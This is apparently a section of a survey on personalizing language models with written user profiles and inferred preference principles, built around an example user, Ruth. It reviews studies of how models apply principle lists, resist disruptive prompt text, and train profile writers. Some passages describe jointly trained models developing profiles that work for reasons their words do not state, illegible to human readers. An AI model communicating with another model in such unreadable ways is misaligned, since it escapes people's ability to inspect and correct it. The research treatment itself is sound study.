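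To find out why Ruth's twentieth email doesn't follow her profile, a researcher could compare the real conversation with filler of the same length, with an unrelated conversation, and with a run that never had the profile. If filler weakens the profile's effect as much as the real conversation does, length is the likely cause, but if only real conversations weaken it, the likely cause is their content. The run without a profile would show whether the email has returned to what the model writes by default or changed in some other way. None of these studies makes all three comparisons for a written profile.

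## Lists of inferred principles and the model that applies them

Drift should matter less when a model uses a list of principles to choose between two drafts, because the software can resend the list with each choice. But the model still has to interpret each rule and combine it with the others, and the list doesn't specify how. This can make a list harder to check than it looks, even though its rules are short and separate, unlike a paragraph about someone's character.

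### From choices to principles

Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, starts with written principles and has a model use them to judge which of two responses is better. Findeis and colleagues reverse this. Their method, inverse constitutional AI, starts with people's choices and works back to principles in five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of texts, sees which one the person chose, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice.
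2. The system groups similar proposals, using numerical representations of their wording.
3. It picks one proposal at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. The system discards principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

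A model then receives the list with each pair of texts and picks one. The list's reconstruction accuracy is the share of the model's picks that match the person's.

Much of the method's accuracy depends on steps 4 and 5. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random selection of principles, accuracy in one test fell from 66 to 41 percent. Step 1 may be the weakest, because later steps can remove a bad principle but not repair it. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the method and got rules such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. They then asked for more general rules, took the most central proposal from each group, and inferred principles from several similar pairs at once. Accuracy rose from 71.2 to 76.2 percent on pairs with a clear winner, but only from 60.65 to 60.75 percent on ordinary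 pairs.

### Whether the list changes the choices

A model may already favour the responses people choose, so Findeis and colleagues tested their lists on AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between responses, and on a copy with every choice reversed. GPT-4o wrote the lists, and both models in the table applied them to pairs of responses that GPT-4o had not been given when it wrote the lists.

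| Model and choices | Accuracy without a list | Accuracy with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversed | 35.9% | 39.5% |

On the original choices, the list made GPT-4o slightly less accurate. One likely reason is that the prompt told the model to choose at random when no rule applied, so it could not use its own judgment on those pairs. On the reversed choices, the list raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 40 points, which shows that the text had a large effect. The same lists had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two Claude 3 models fell in between, reaching about 59 percent accuracy with the best list.

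The large effect in GPT-4o doesn't show that it applied the rules one by one. Reversing all of its default choices would have scored 72.3 percent, higher than the average for any of these lists. Findeis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a few rules opposed to a model's default preferences may evoke an "opposite persona", which reverses its choices even on pairs that the rules don't cover.

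The same researchers also swapped lists between people, which few studies of written profiles do. They inferred three principles for each of two people who had compared chatbot answers on the site Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o matched 93.1 percent of the first person's choices with that person's own list, and 83.3 percent with either the other person's list or none. For the second person, it matched 94.4 percent with their own list, 79.6 percent with the other's and 88.9 percent with none. But the two people had made only 12 and 9 choices, so compared with no list, their own lists added about one correct choice for the first person and half a choice for the second. The researchers had also inferred the lists from these same choices and picked two people with different tastes, so the swap was not a matched control.

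A larger swap used two groups of people born in different regions. On the first group's 30 choices, accuracy was 77.2 percent with that group's list, 58.3 percent with no list and 50.0 percent with the other group's list. On the second group's 80 choices, accuracy was 61.5 percent with its own list, 57.1 percent with no list and 37.9 percent with the first group's list. The first group's lists mostly favoured concise answers and the second group's often favoured more detail, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy when the lists were swapped. Here too, the researchers tested each list on the choices they had inferred it from.

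### Three principles and two drafts

Suppose a profile writer infers three principles from Ruth's past choices:

- Prefer the email that answers in the first sentence.
- Prefer the shorter email.
- Prefer the more considerate email.

Ruth's assistant has written two refusals. Draft A is five lines long. It refuses in the first sentence, then gives a reason and suggests a colleague. Draft B is two lines long and thanks the organizer before refusing. The first principle favours A and the second favours B. The third is vague because being considerate could mean being helpful, which favours A, or opening politely, which favours B.

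| How the principles combine | "Considerate" means helpful | "Considerate" means polite |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | B |
| Answering first takes priority | A | A |
| Brevity takes priority | B | B |

The list doesn't specify which row or column to use. Under a majority vote, the vaguest principle decides the result. If a language model receives the list and picks a draft, Ruth can't tell from its choice which row or column it used, or whether it used the list at all.

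### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues measured how much this gap matters. They divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favours or whether it applies at all, and an executor combines the results into a choice. In the original method the executor is a prompted language model. The researchers compared it with four executors whose rules anyone can inspect:

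- a majority vote over the principles
- a priority vote, which follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training pairs
- a single decision tree, which asks about one principle after another
- a large set of such trees whose results add up

The experiments used three datasets. These were AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which is a collection of conversations on values and controversial topics. Six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, each inferred and applied principles on every dataset, which gave 18 combinations of model and dataset. Each list had 30 principles.

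The researchers also tried to improve the principles with a refined method that checks each candidate on a small sample and drops poor ones early. If a principle is only moderately accurate, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of its successes and failures. The rewritten principle often includes an exception, as in "provides concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity". The table shows averages on new pairs.

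| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with prompted model, original | Agreement with prompted model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Set of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

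The margins of error are about 2 or 3 points for accuracy and 4 to 6 for agreement. With the original principles, the prompted model and the majority vote used the same list but made different choices in 26.6 percent of cases. Each pair has only two options, so whenever the two methods differed, exactly one matched the person's choice. Given the 3.8-point gap in accuracy, the prompted model alone was right in about 15 percent of all cases, and the majority vote alone in about 11 percent.

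Refinement almost closed the accuracy gap between the two executors, but they still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Each was right in about half of those disagreements. Two systems can therefore use the same list with similar accuracy and still treat a user differently in one case out of five.

In one list, which DeepSeek v3.1 inferred from AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 original principles applied to none of the 128 test pairs. With this list, the majority vote scored 61.7 percent and the prompted model 68.0 percent. This suggests that the prompted model did better because it could use its existing preferences about answers when the listed principles didn't apply, while the majority vote had only the list.

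### The missing baseline

Clifford and colleagues don't report how often the models would have matched people's choices without any principles, so it is unclear how much of the 64.5 percent depends on the list. This matters because they asked the models which response was "better overall" in light of the principles, which leaves more room for the models' own preferences than telling them to choose at random when no principle applies.

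In the earlier AlpacaEval results, GPT-4o matched 72.6 percent of choices without a list. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, it matched 64.1 percent with the original principles and 68.0 percent with the refined ones. The test pairs and prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think the list improved on the default.

The majority vote can also have this problem. The annotator's prompt includes an instruction to choose the text that "fits better overall" when uncertain. If a principle is vague, the model's default preferences can therefore influence the vote and be mistaken for the effect of the principle.

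Henneking and Beger used a different control, an irrelevant list with rules such as preferring cats to dogs. On pairs with a clear winner, the model matched 47.0 percent of choices with the irrelevant list and 71.2 percent with the list inferred by the original method, so the content of the inferred list evidently mattered. On ordinary pairs from a dataset about harmless responses, the figures were 56.6 and 60.65 percent. With 500 test pairs, some of that 4-point difference could be chance. The irrelevant list may also lower the match rate compared with no list, by distracting the model or making it rely less on its own judgment.

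### One choice fits several principles

A list of inferred principles may reproduce every choice an annotator made and still give the wrong reasons for those choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which the annotator preferred, is longer and asks what the two words mean. A model might infer that the annotator prefers detail, but the annotator's written explanation was that the first response sounded snarky and dismissive.

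Both principles predict this choice, but they predict different choices when the longer response is ruder. More choices would rule out some explanations, though not necessarily all. On PRISM, Clifford and colleagues obtained two lists from different discoverers that matched 65.7 and 66.0 percent of new choices. The list from DeepSeek v3.1 emphasized relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the one from GPT-4o-mini had more about practical advice and inviting the user to elaborate. The lists give different pictures of the people behind the data, and their accuracy scores are no reason to prefer one to the other.

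To address this, Bell and colleagues infer principles from the annotators' reasons as well as their choices. They also add principles from people's general statements about how AI should behave, because everyday choices seldom reveal concerns such as safety. When 51 people compared the resulting list with one inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred the new list for their own use. But another 50 people, who rated principles from both lists one at a time, showed no clear preference. People's approval of the list also doesn't show that the annotators' stated reasons were their real ones. To use this method, Ruth's assistant would have to ask her why she chose each draft.

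### The same principle in different models

Clifford and colleagues tested whether principles carry over from one model to another by giving several models the same principles and pairs of responses. Two models agreed in 82.8 percent of cases on whether an original principle applied. When both treated it as relevant, they agreed 72.2 percent of the time on which response it favoured (73.0 percent with refined principles), compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

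Some of that disagreement is noise. When a model judged the same principle and pair twice, its answers matched only 80.5 percent of the time on average, even though the researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another almost as often, in 78 to 80 percent of cases, but GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed with the others in only 65 to 67 percent. Switching between strong models may therefore change how a list is applied only a little, while switching to a small, cheap model may change it more.

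Vague wording adds to the disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models judged whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85 percent. These rules are broader than most personal preferences, but the word "considerate" is vague too.

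He et al. borrowed two remedies from law. One is to tell the models how to read a rule, for instance narrowly or in light of its purpose. The other is to rewrite the rule until different readings lead to the same judgment. Both made the models more consistent. However, five models can agree on a reading of "considerate" that differs from Ruth's.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes adding a set of cases that people have decided, to illustrate what each principle means. Ruth's own past choices could serve as the cases. They would help clarify what she means, but they could conflict with any principle she later changed, as old emails could conflict with an edited profile.

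### Longer lists and different wording

Adding principles could settle more conflicts, but it also gives a model more to follow. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as required words and paragraph counts. With 80 rules, none of the models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, produced responses that followed all of them, whatever the format of the list.

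The result sounds worse than it is, because a response that breaks a single rule counts as a failure. If a model follows each rule 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in 60 percent of responses with 10 rules and in under 2 percent with 80. For a profile, the share of rules the model follows is more informative.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured how many rules GPT-4o mini, an old model, could handle. Each rule replaces one word with another in meaningless text. The rules don't interact, and a program can check each replacement. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

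Preferences interact, which makes long lists harder to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that conflicts increased with the number of instructions, and that this explains part of the fall in adherence. Many of the conflicts are mild. For example, a response can meet limits on word count, sentence count and words per sentence all at once, but each limit leaves less room to meet the others.

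Most inferred principles can't be checked by a program, and a model judge may miss failures. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a judge found that 65.7 percent of responses followed all ten of their instructions, while a program found that 21.3 percent did.

Lists used to choose between texts have a different limit, because each principle contributes to one decision instead of adding a requirement to the output. In a test by Findeis and colleagues with three true preferences, accuracy rose from 52 percent with one inferred principle to 87 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. Clifford and colleagues' majority vote improved little beyond 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena it got worse because weak principles began to outvote good ones.

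The wording of the principles also matters, and the best wording may depend on how the list is used. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B choose between responses using one principle at a time. The odds that its choices matched people's were 1.27 times as high for positively worded principles, such as "most reliable", as for negatively worded ones, such as "least unreliable". At that ratio, a match rate of 55 percent with negative wording would rise to about 61 percent with positive wording.

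They then trained a version of the model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. For each principle, a judge compared the trained model's responses with those the same model gave before this training. The trained model won only 45.5 percent of the comparisons on average, so it followed the typical principle slightly less well than before. It did best on avoiding aggression (62.7 percent) and being cautious with medical advice (62.0 percent), and worst on broad ideals such as putting humanity first (24.7 percent).

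Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. The evidence for an effect of wording alone is weak. The principle with the lowest score, on ethical sensitivity, was also negatively worded, and the training data came from conversations about harmful requests, which would favour rules about avoiding harm. The judge was another copy of a small, old model. A version trained on only 15 of the 58 principles had almost the same average score, 45.9 percent, so many of the 58 may have contributed little.

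Training on a list can still change behaviour in the direction its text suggests. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of the model Mistral 7B, one on their own list and one on the list inferred from choices alone. Their own list put more emphasis on safety and ethics. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of the first model's responses to 100 hostile prompts and 37 percent of the second's. The two models scored nearly the same on general knowledge and social bias, so standard benchmarks would not have shown the difference.

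### What a transparent executor restores

If nobody can see how a prompted model combines the principles, a designer could have it judge one principle at a time and count the votes with ordinary software. Ruth could then see which principles favoured each draft. If the existing votes stay fixed, adding a principle can never move the result away from the draft it favours, much as a correction in a linear preference model always moves the weight in the right direction. With refined principles, the majority vote was 0.9 points less accurate than the prompted model, well within the margin of error, but with the original principles it was 3.8 points less accurate.

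Each principle has a predictable but small effect on the outcome. In a majority vote over 30 principles, deleting one changes the outcome only if the vote was tied or had a margin of one. A priority vote gives the top principle far more influence, but it was less accurate than the majority vote.

A person can follow a small decision tree from question to answer, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a small tree can't compute a majority vote over many principles. Suppose there are d principles, with d odd, and each favours one of two drafts. A branch can end in "choose A" only after checking at least (d + 1)/2 principles that favour A, because otherwise the remaining ones could overturn the result. Each branch therefore covers only a small part of the possible vote patterns, and the tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints. For 29 principles, that is 16,384. A readable tree must rely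 on a few principles and ignore most of the others, which may be why the single tree was the least accurate executor.

None of these executors makes the votes transparent. A language model still produces the votes on which draft is more considerate, and they may change if it is run again. If Ruth changes "considerate" to "polite", she cannot calculate the new votes, though she can calculate the result once she has them.

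The larger limitation is that these executors choose between finished texts, while Ruth usually wants a text written. A model could write several drafts and let the vote pick one, but a principle about signing with her full name cannot help if every draft ends with her initial. The vote can also fail to produce a winner, even with only three drafts. If one principle ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

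The alternative is to put the list in the prompt and leave the language model to combine the principles as it writes. Henneking and Beger tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, using one list of five rules and one of ten. For each list, a judge preferred the responses written with it in 46.7 percent of comparisons, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. The responses did get shorter, as expected from the rules about clarity and conciseness in both lists.

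## Getting the model to depend on its profile

A profile in the prompt may have little effect if the model could do well in training without using one. Training adjusts a model to give a high probability to the text that comes next, which is often predictable without a profile. Suppose the model is drafting Ruth's reply to a thread that contains three of her emails, each signed "R." The model can predict the sign-off from the thread, so a profile that mentions it hardly improves the prediction.

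Predicting which response a user will prefer involves the same problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models, which score responses, on pairs where one response fitted a particular user's stated needs. Without the user's profile, the models chose that response 70 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of what these users wanted, such as clear structure and practical advice, is what most people want. A profile could help only with the remaining 25 to 30 percent, and adding the raw profile to the prompt did not help.

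### The cost of ignoring a profile

*Steerable by Design* calculates what a model loses by ignoring a description of the text it has to predict. Let C be the context, Y the next L tokens in the training data, and F the control text that describes them. The training loss per token is the average of

−(1/L) log p_θ(Y | C, F)

where p_θ is the probability the model gives to the actual text. For any particular context and control text, the average of −log p_θ has two parts. One is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. The other is the divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss per token is therefore H(Y | C, F)/L.

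A model that ignores F gives the same probabilities whatever F says. The best it can do is match how often each continuation follows the context, so its loss can't fall below H(Y | C)/L. The difference between the two minimums is

[H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)] / L = I(Y; F | C) / L

This quantity is in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Its formula has the same form as the dependence measure, but Y is the text in the training data instead of the model's own output. It therefore measures how much a model could gain by using the control text, not how much the model does use it.

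Suppose half of all writers sign their emails with an initial and half with their full name. Each email is 50 tokens long, and the profile determines the sign-off but predicts nothing else.

| What the thread reveals about the sign-off | Uncertainty without the profile | Cost of ignoring the profile, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 nats | 0.0139 nats |
| A clue that is right 95% of the time | 0.199 nats | 0.0040 nats |
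| The answer, with certainty | 0 | 0 |

A fairly reliable clue removes more than 70 percent of the penalty. If the thread and the profile always agree in training, the model has no examples of what to do when Ruth edits the profile and the thread contradicts it. The film recommender that raised its ratings of every genre alike had a related problem, because its training data contained no mismatched pairs of users and films.

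### Raising the cost during pretraining

*Steerable by Design* changed the training data to make the context less informative. It trained Mancelle-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on documents divided into segments of about 256 tokens. Each segment came with a control signal that listed some features the segment contained and some it lacked. The features came from the internal activity of another language model and were sorted into 844 groups, each with a short description. The control signal was a list of topics and styles, not a profile of a person. A separate part of the network processes the list, and the processing of the ordinary text can draw on that part but can't alter it.

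They then cut the documents at 15 percent of the segment boundaries and shuffled what followed, so that a passage might continue with text from an unrelated document. This made the context a worse guide to the next segment, while the control signal still described that segment correctly. At these boundaries, the list of missing features contained the strongest features of the original continuation, which indicated what not to expect.

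In Ruth's example, splicing would give 15 percent of the threads a reply from a random writer. The clue would then be right about 88 percent of the time instead of 95. If the model can't tell which threads contain a splice, ignoring the profile would increase its loss by 0.0072 nats per token, up from 0.0040 without splicing.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included 361,000 conversations whose replies had an arbitrary theme. An answer about the price of beef, for instance, might use the language of mortgages. They chose GPT-4.1-mini over the newer GPT-5.6 Luna to write the replies because GPT-4.1-mini's themes changed more of the features that the control signal describes. They discarded about 12 percent of the replies because the theme had changed the answer to a question with only one correct answer.

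To test the result, they steered models towards a concept and then tried to remove the concept by adding text to the request. When an automated search chose the text, Mancelle-3B kept 92 percent of its original score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, steered by an instruction in the prompt, kept 26 and 19 percent. But Pythia-2.8B, an older model fine-tuned on the themed conversations with the theme stated in its prompt, kept 85 percent, and it had expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B before the text was added. Fine-tuning alone can therefore make a model much more responsive to text in its prompt. The advantage of pretraining was clearer under a stronger attack, in which a model trained to write the disruptive text removed 21 of 47 concepts from the fine-tuned Pythia model and 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B.

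A smaller experiment compared a 412-million-parameter version with an ordinary model of nearly the same size, trained on the same documents. On a scale from 0 to 2, the version with a control signal scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after attacks on its input, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. Splicing made steering 12.2 percent stronger at the highest setting but had no clear effect on resistance to attack, so most of the benefit probably came from the control signal and its separate channel.

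The method also has limitations that matter for profiles. When the researchers described a concept in negative terms to make the model avoid it, the model was steered towards it instead, so a profile entry such as "No exclamation marks" could encourage exclamation marks. Reversing the sign of the control signal did work, but that can't be done by editing the profile's text. Mancelle-3B was slightly weaker on general benchmarks than the fine-tuned Pythia model and much weaker than Qwen2.5-3B. Labelling enough text to train on without repetition would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

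### Training against other people's profiles

A model that already exists can instead learn from comparisons between profiles. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) trains a model to raise an estimate of the dependence between its responses and a list of principles. With K different lists, c₁ to c_K, and a response yᵢ that belongs with the list cᵢ, the estimate is the average of

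log [ p(yᵢ | x, cᵢ) / ((1/K) × the sum of p(yᵢ | x, cⱼ) over all K lists) ]

A model that ignores the lists scores zero, because every probability in the formula is then the same. With two lists, a response that is nine times as likely under its own list as under the other scores log 1.8, or 0.59 nats, where the maximum is 0.69. Like the dependence measure, the formula doesn't distinguish following a list from doing the opposite, so the example responses have to determine the direction of the effect. The researchers also warn that the method could produce models that follow harmful principles.

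The lists must differ in ways that change behaviour. *ENIGMA* (2025) used this method with pairs of opposing principles, but its first set of negative principles gave a weak training signal. The paper attributes this to simple negations that shared most of their words with the principles they negated. Rewriting them to describe a different approach improved the signal.

Two other methods use material from other users. *Less Is Personal* trains a small program to choose which of a user's records to put in the prompt, and gives a record extra credit if it helps more than matched records from other people. Without that extra credit, output quality fell significantly. The language model stays fixed, so the training changes which records it receives but not how it responds to them. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model to prefer a user's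 own book review to one written by another user or by a language model. Both kinds of comparison review worked about equally well. Model-written reviews are easier to obtain, but a model trained on them could learn to pick out the user's review by how human it sounds, which has nothing to do with the user's taste.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) varies the persona during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It argues on theoretical grounds that training without this variation reinforces the styles in which the model already answers correctly, mostly its default ones. Training with many personas exposes the model to other styles and should make it follow a persona more consistently.

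None of these methods trains a model on an edited profile alongside old evidence that contradicts it. Splicing comes closest, because it makes the context conflict with the control signal.

### POPI: training the profile writer

The methods above mostly take the control text as given and change how a model responds to it. POPI trains the profile writer as well, and uses one objective for both models. Chen and colleagues start from pairs of responses where the user preferred y₁ to y₂. For each pair, they measure how much the profile z favours the preferred response:

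margin = log [p(y₁ | x, z) / p₀(y₁ | x)] − log [p(y₂ | x, z) / p₀(y₂ | x)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability without a profile, β is a fixed scale, and σ, as before, turns a number into a probability. If Ruth's profile triples the probability of a short refusal she preferred and halves the probability of a long one she rejected, the margin is log 6, or about 1.8. A larger margin gives a lower loss.

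Training has two stages. In the first, the conditioned model stays fixed while the profile writer produces eight candidate profiles from a user's evidence. Reinforcement learning then makes the lower-loss candidates more likely and penalises the writer for moving too far from its original style. In the optional second stage, the conditioned model learns to use the finished profiles. The evidence reaches this model only through the text of the profiles.

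The average loss equals the conditioned model's error in predicting the user's choices, plus a constant, minus I(choice; profile | task). The last term lowers the loss only if the profile contains information about the user's preferences that the task doesn't already supply.

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small and now old model, for both roles. Users supplied four or eight pairs of responses as evidence. The three tasks were explaining science at a suitable level, writing reviews with a preferred tone and length, and responding to invented people with detailed personas. The table shows how often GPT-4o, given the user's true persona, preferred each method's response to the default one. The margins of error are about 3 to 5 points.

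| What the model received | Explanations | Reviews | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Profile from the untrained writer | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI profile | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Raw evidence, model fine-tuned | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| POPI profile, model fine-tuned | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

Training the writer improved performance on every task, even though the model reading the profiles had not changed. On explanations, it also shortened the average profile from 536 tokens to 53. To check whether the shorter length explained the improvement, Chen and colleagues asked the untrained writer for short profiles. These averaged 79 tokens and did no better than its long ones, at 47.5 percent, so the gain came from what the trained writer put in the profiles.

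Fine-tuning the conditioned model helped a great deal with invented personas but hardly at all with explanations. With explanations, the profile moved the model's probabilities towards the preferred response in 80 percent of pairs after fine-tuning, up from 71 percent, but the judge's verdicts on the written explanations stayed the same. A lower training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better response.

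Chen and colleagues also gave the profiles to eight models not used in the training. On average, the responses beat the default 70.8 percent of the time for explanations and 79.9 percent for reviews, compared with 55.8 and 54.3 percent when the profiles came from the untrained writer. For invented personas the average was only 52.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with a profile than without one, at 37.6 percent.

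Several variations made little difference. Using a different formula for learning from preferences or changing the instructions around the profile gave almost the same results. Writing a new profile for each request raised the result for explanations from 63.8 to 66.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

Alternating repeatedly between training the writer and the conditioned model had a much larger effect. With a 1-billion-parameter model in both roles, the profiles grew from 223 tokens to an average of almost exactly 2,048, which suggests that most ran into a length limit. These profiles won 54.6 percent of comparisons when used with the conditioned model trained alongside the writer, but only 17.0 percent with the original version of that model, compared with 52.5 percent for profiles from the two-stage method. The two models had apparently adapted to each other so that the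 profiles were useless or even harmful to another model.

### Profiles that work for unstated reasons

POPI rewards a profile for its effect on the conditioned model, whether or not that effect matches what the words mean to a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't rule out profiles tailored to one model. They checked for meaningless strings and found that 99.8 percent of the tokens were common English words, but common words can also affect a model in ways unrelated to their meaning.

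One of their examples concerns an invented 50-year-old civil engineer from Romania who cares about sustainability. The trained writer's profile begins "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics", which describes an assistant rather than the engineer. The researchers' explanation is that the writer falls back on its original habits when the evidence reveals little about the user. A reader could not tell from this profile how it might affect a response or which line to correct.

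A profile can also contain a line that affects responses in a way nobody would want. For a user in middle school, the trained writer noted that preferred responses "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". Given this profile, the model wrote that a thermostat turns on the heating to cool a room that is too hot. A model this small could make that mistake without any profile, but the line encourages inaccuracy, which happened to accompany simple explanations in the evidence.

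The tests on other models are the best evidence that most of POPI's effect on explanations and reviews comes from the ordinary meaning of the profiles, since a private code between two models should not help eight others. But language models share training data and tendencies, so they may all respond to an association that a person wouldn't notice.

Like POPI, *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) applies this pressure. It predicts whether an argument will change someone's mind, and it trains its profile writer to produce 16 candidate profiles and prefer those that score best.

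Freezing the profile writer removes this pressure, which is partly why Sorensen and colleagues only prompted theirs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, freezing the writer would have lowered scores by 16 points on explanations and 23 on reviews. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try a compromise called AlignXada in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. AlignXada keeps all its models frozen and changes only the written instructions for adapting a general profile to a task. In each of five rounds, a language model revises the instructions after seeing where they led to poor results on 20 examples. AlignXada then keeps the version that did best on separate users.

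Adapted profiles improved performance in 33 of 39 combinations of task and conditioned model, and were less than a quarter of the original length. The average gain across all 39 was 3.8 points. The original profiles supported 97.5 percent of the claims in the adapted ones. When an original profile contained the preference a question depended on, the adapted profile kept it in 83.3 percent of cases. But the original profiles contained that preference in only 34 percent of cases, so most of the missing preferences were absent before the rewriting.

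This audit shows that the rewriting invented little, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour follows from the claims. Even when models are frozen, a text's effect can depend on which model uses it. For professional emails, profiles adapted for each model raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 12.5 points but slightly lowered that of Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. Learned instructions may also fail with new people, as *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports for its own method.

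After any training that rewards a profile's effect, researchers should repeat their earlier checks. They should compare each statement in the new profiles with the evidence, and use those profiles in the swap and edit tests. People who haven't seen the training could try to match profiles to responses. Researchers could also have another model reword the profile without changing its meaning. If the effect disappears, it depended on the particular words. POPI's experiments reworded the instructions around the profile, but not the profile itself.

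### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the main ways to make a profile more effective.

| Remedy | What it can improve | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Leaving out unsuitable preferences | A sentence or two | The model decides what is suitable |
| Profile directly before the request | Strength of the profile's effect | Almost none | More agreement with users who are wrong |
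| Reminders | Following a preference stated earlier | A few tokens each time | The effect is brief, and the model may apply preferences where they don't belong |
| Several responses, keeping the best | Closeness to the requested result | Computation for each attempt, and a way to score it | The score may miss side effects |
| Fine-tuning the conditioned model | Following profiles by default | Training data and access to the parameters | Side effects, and preferences unlike those in training |
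| Training the profile writer | Usefulness of the text to a fixed model | Examples of users' choices, and reinforcement learning | The text may work for reasons it doesn't state |
| Conditional pretraining | Resistance to conflicting text | A new model and a large labelled dataset | Negative descriptions, and weaker general ability |

Changes to the prompt are easy enough to try first, but they can have side effects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a user's profile directly before a question made all 14 models more likely to agree when they shouldn't, by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect was weaker in a long context. The order of statements within the profile can also matter, as it did for PROSE.

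The choice also depends on how the model fails. If Ruth's assistant follows her profile only after a reminder, it can already use the profile, and better instructions may be enough. If one draft in four is right, generating several and choosing among them will help, as it did for rewriting with a small model. Reminders can fail in very long conversations, as they did on PrefEval, so the software should send the profile again in those cases.

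Fine-tuning makes sense when even a correct profile beside the request has little effect. The examples should include cases where the profile and Ruth's old emails disagree, because if the two always match, the model can do almost as well in training without using the profile. The examples should also include requests to which her profile is irrelevant, with responses that show no trace of it. Otherwise, the model may learn to depend on the profile for every request.
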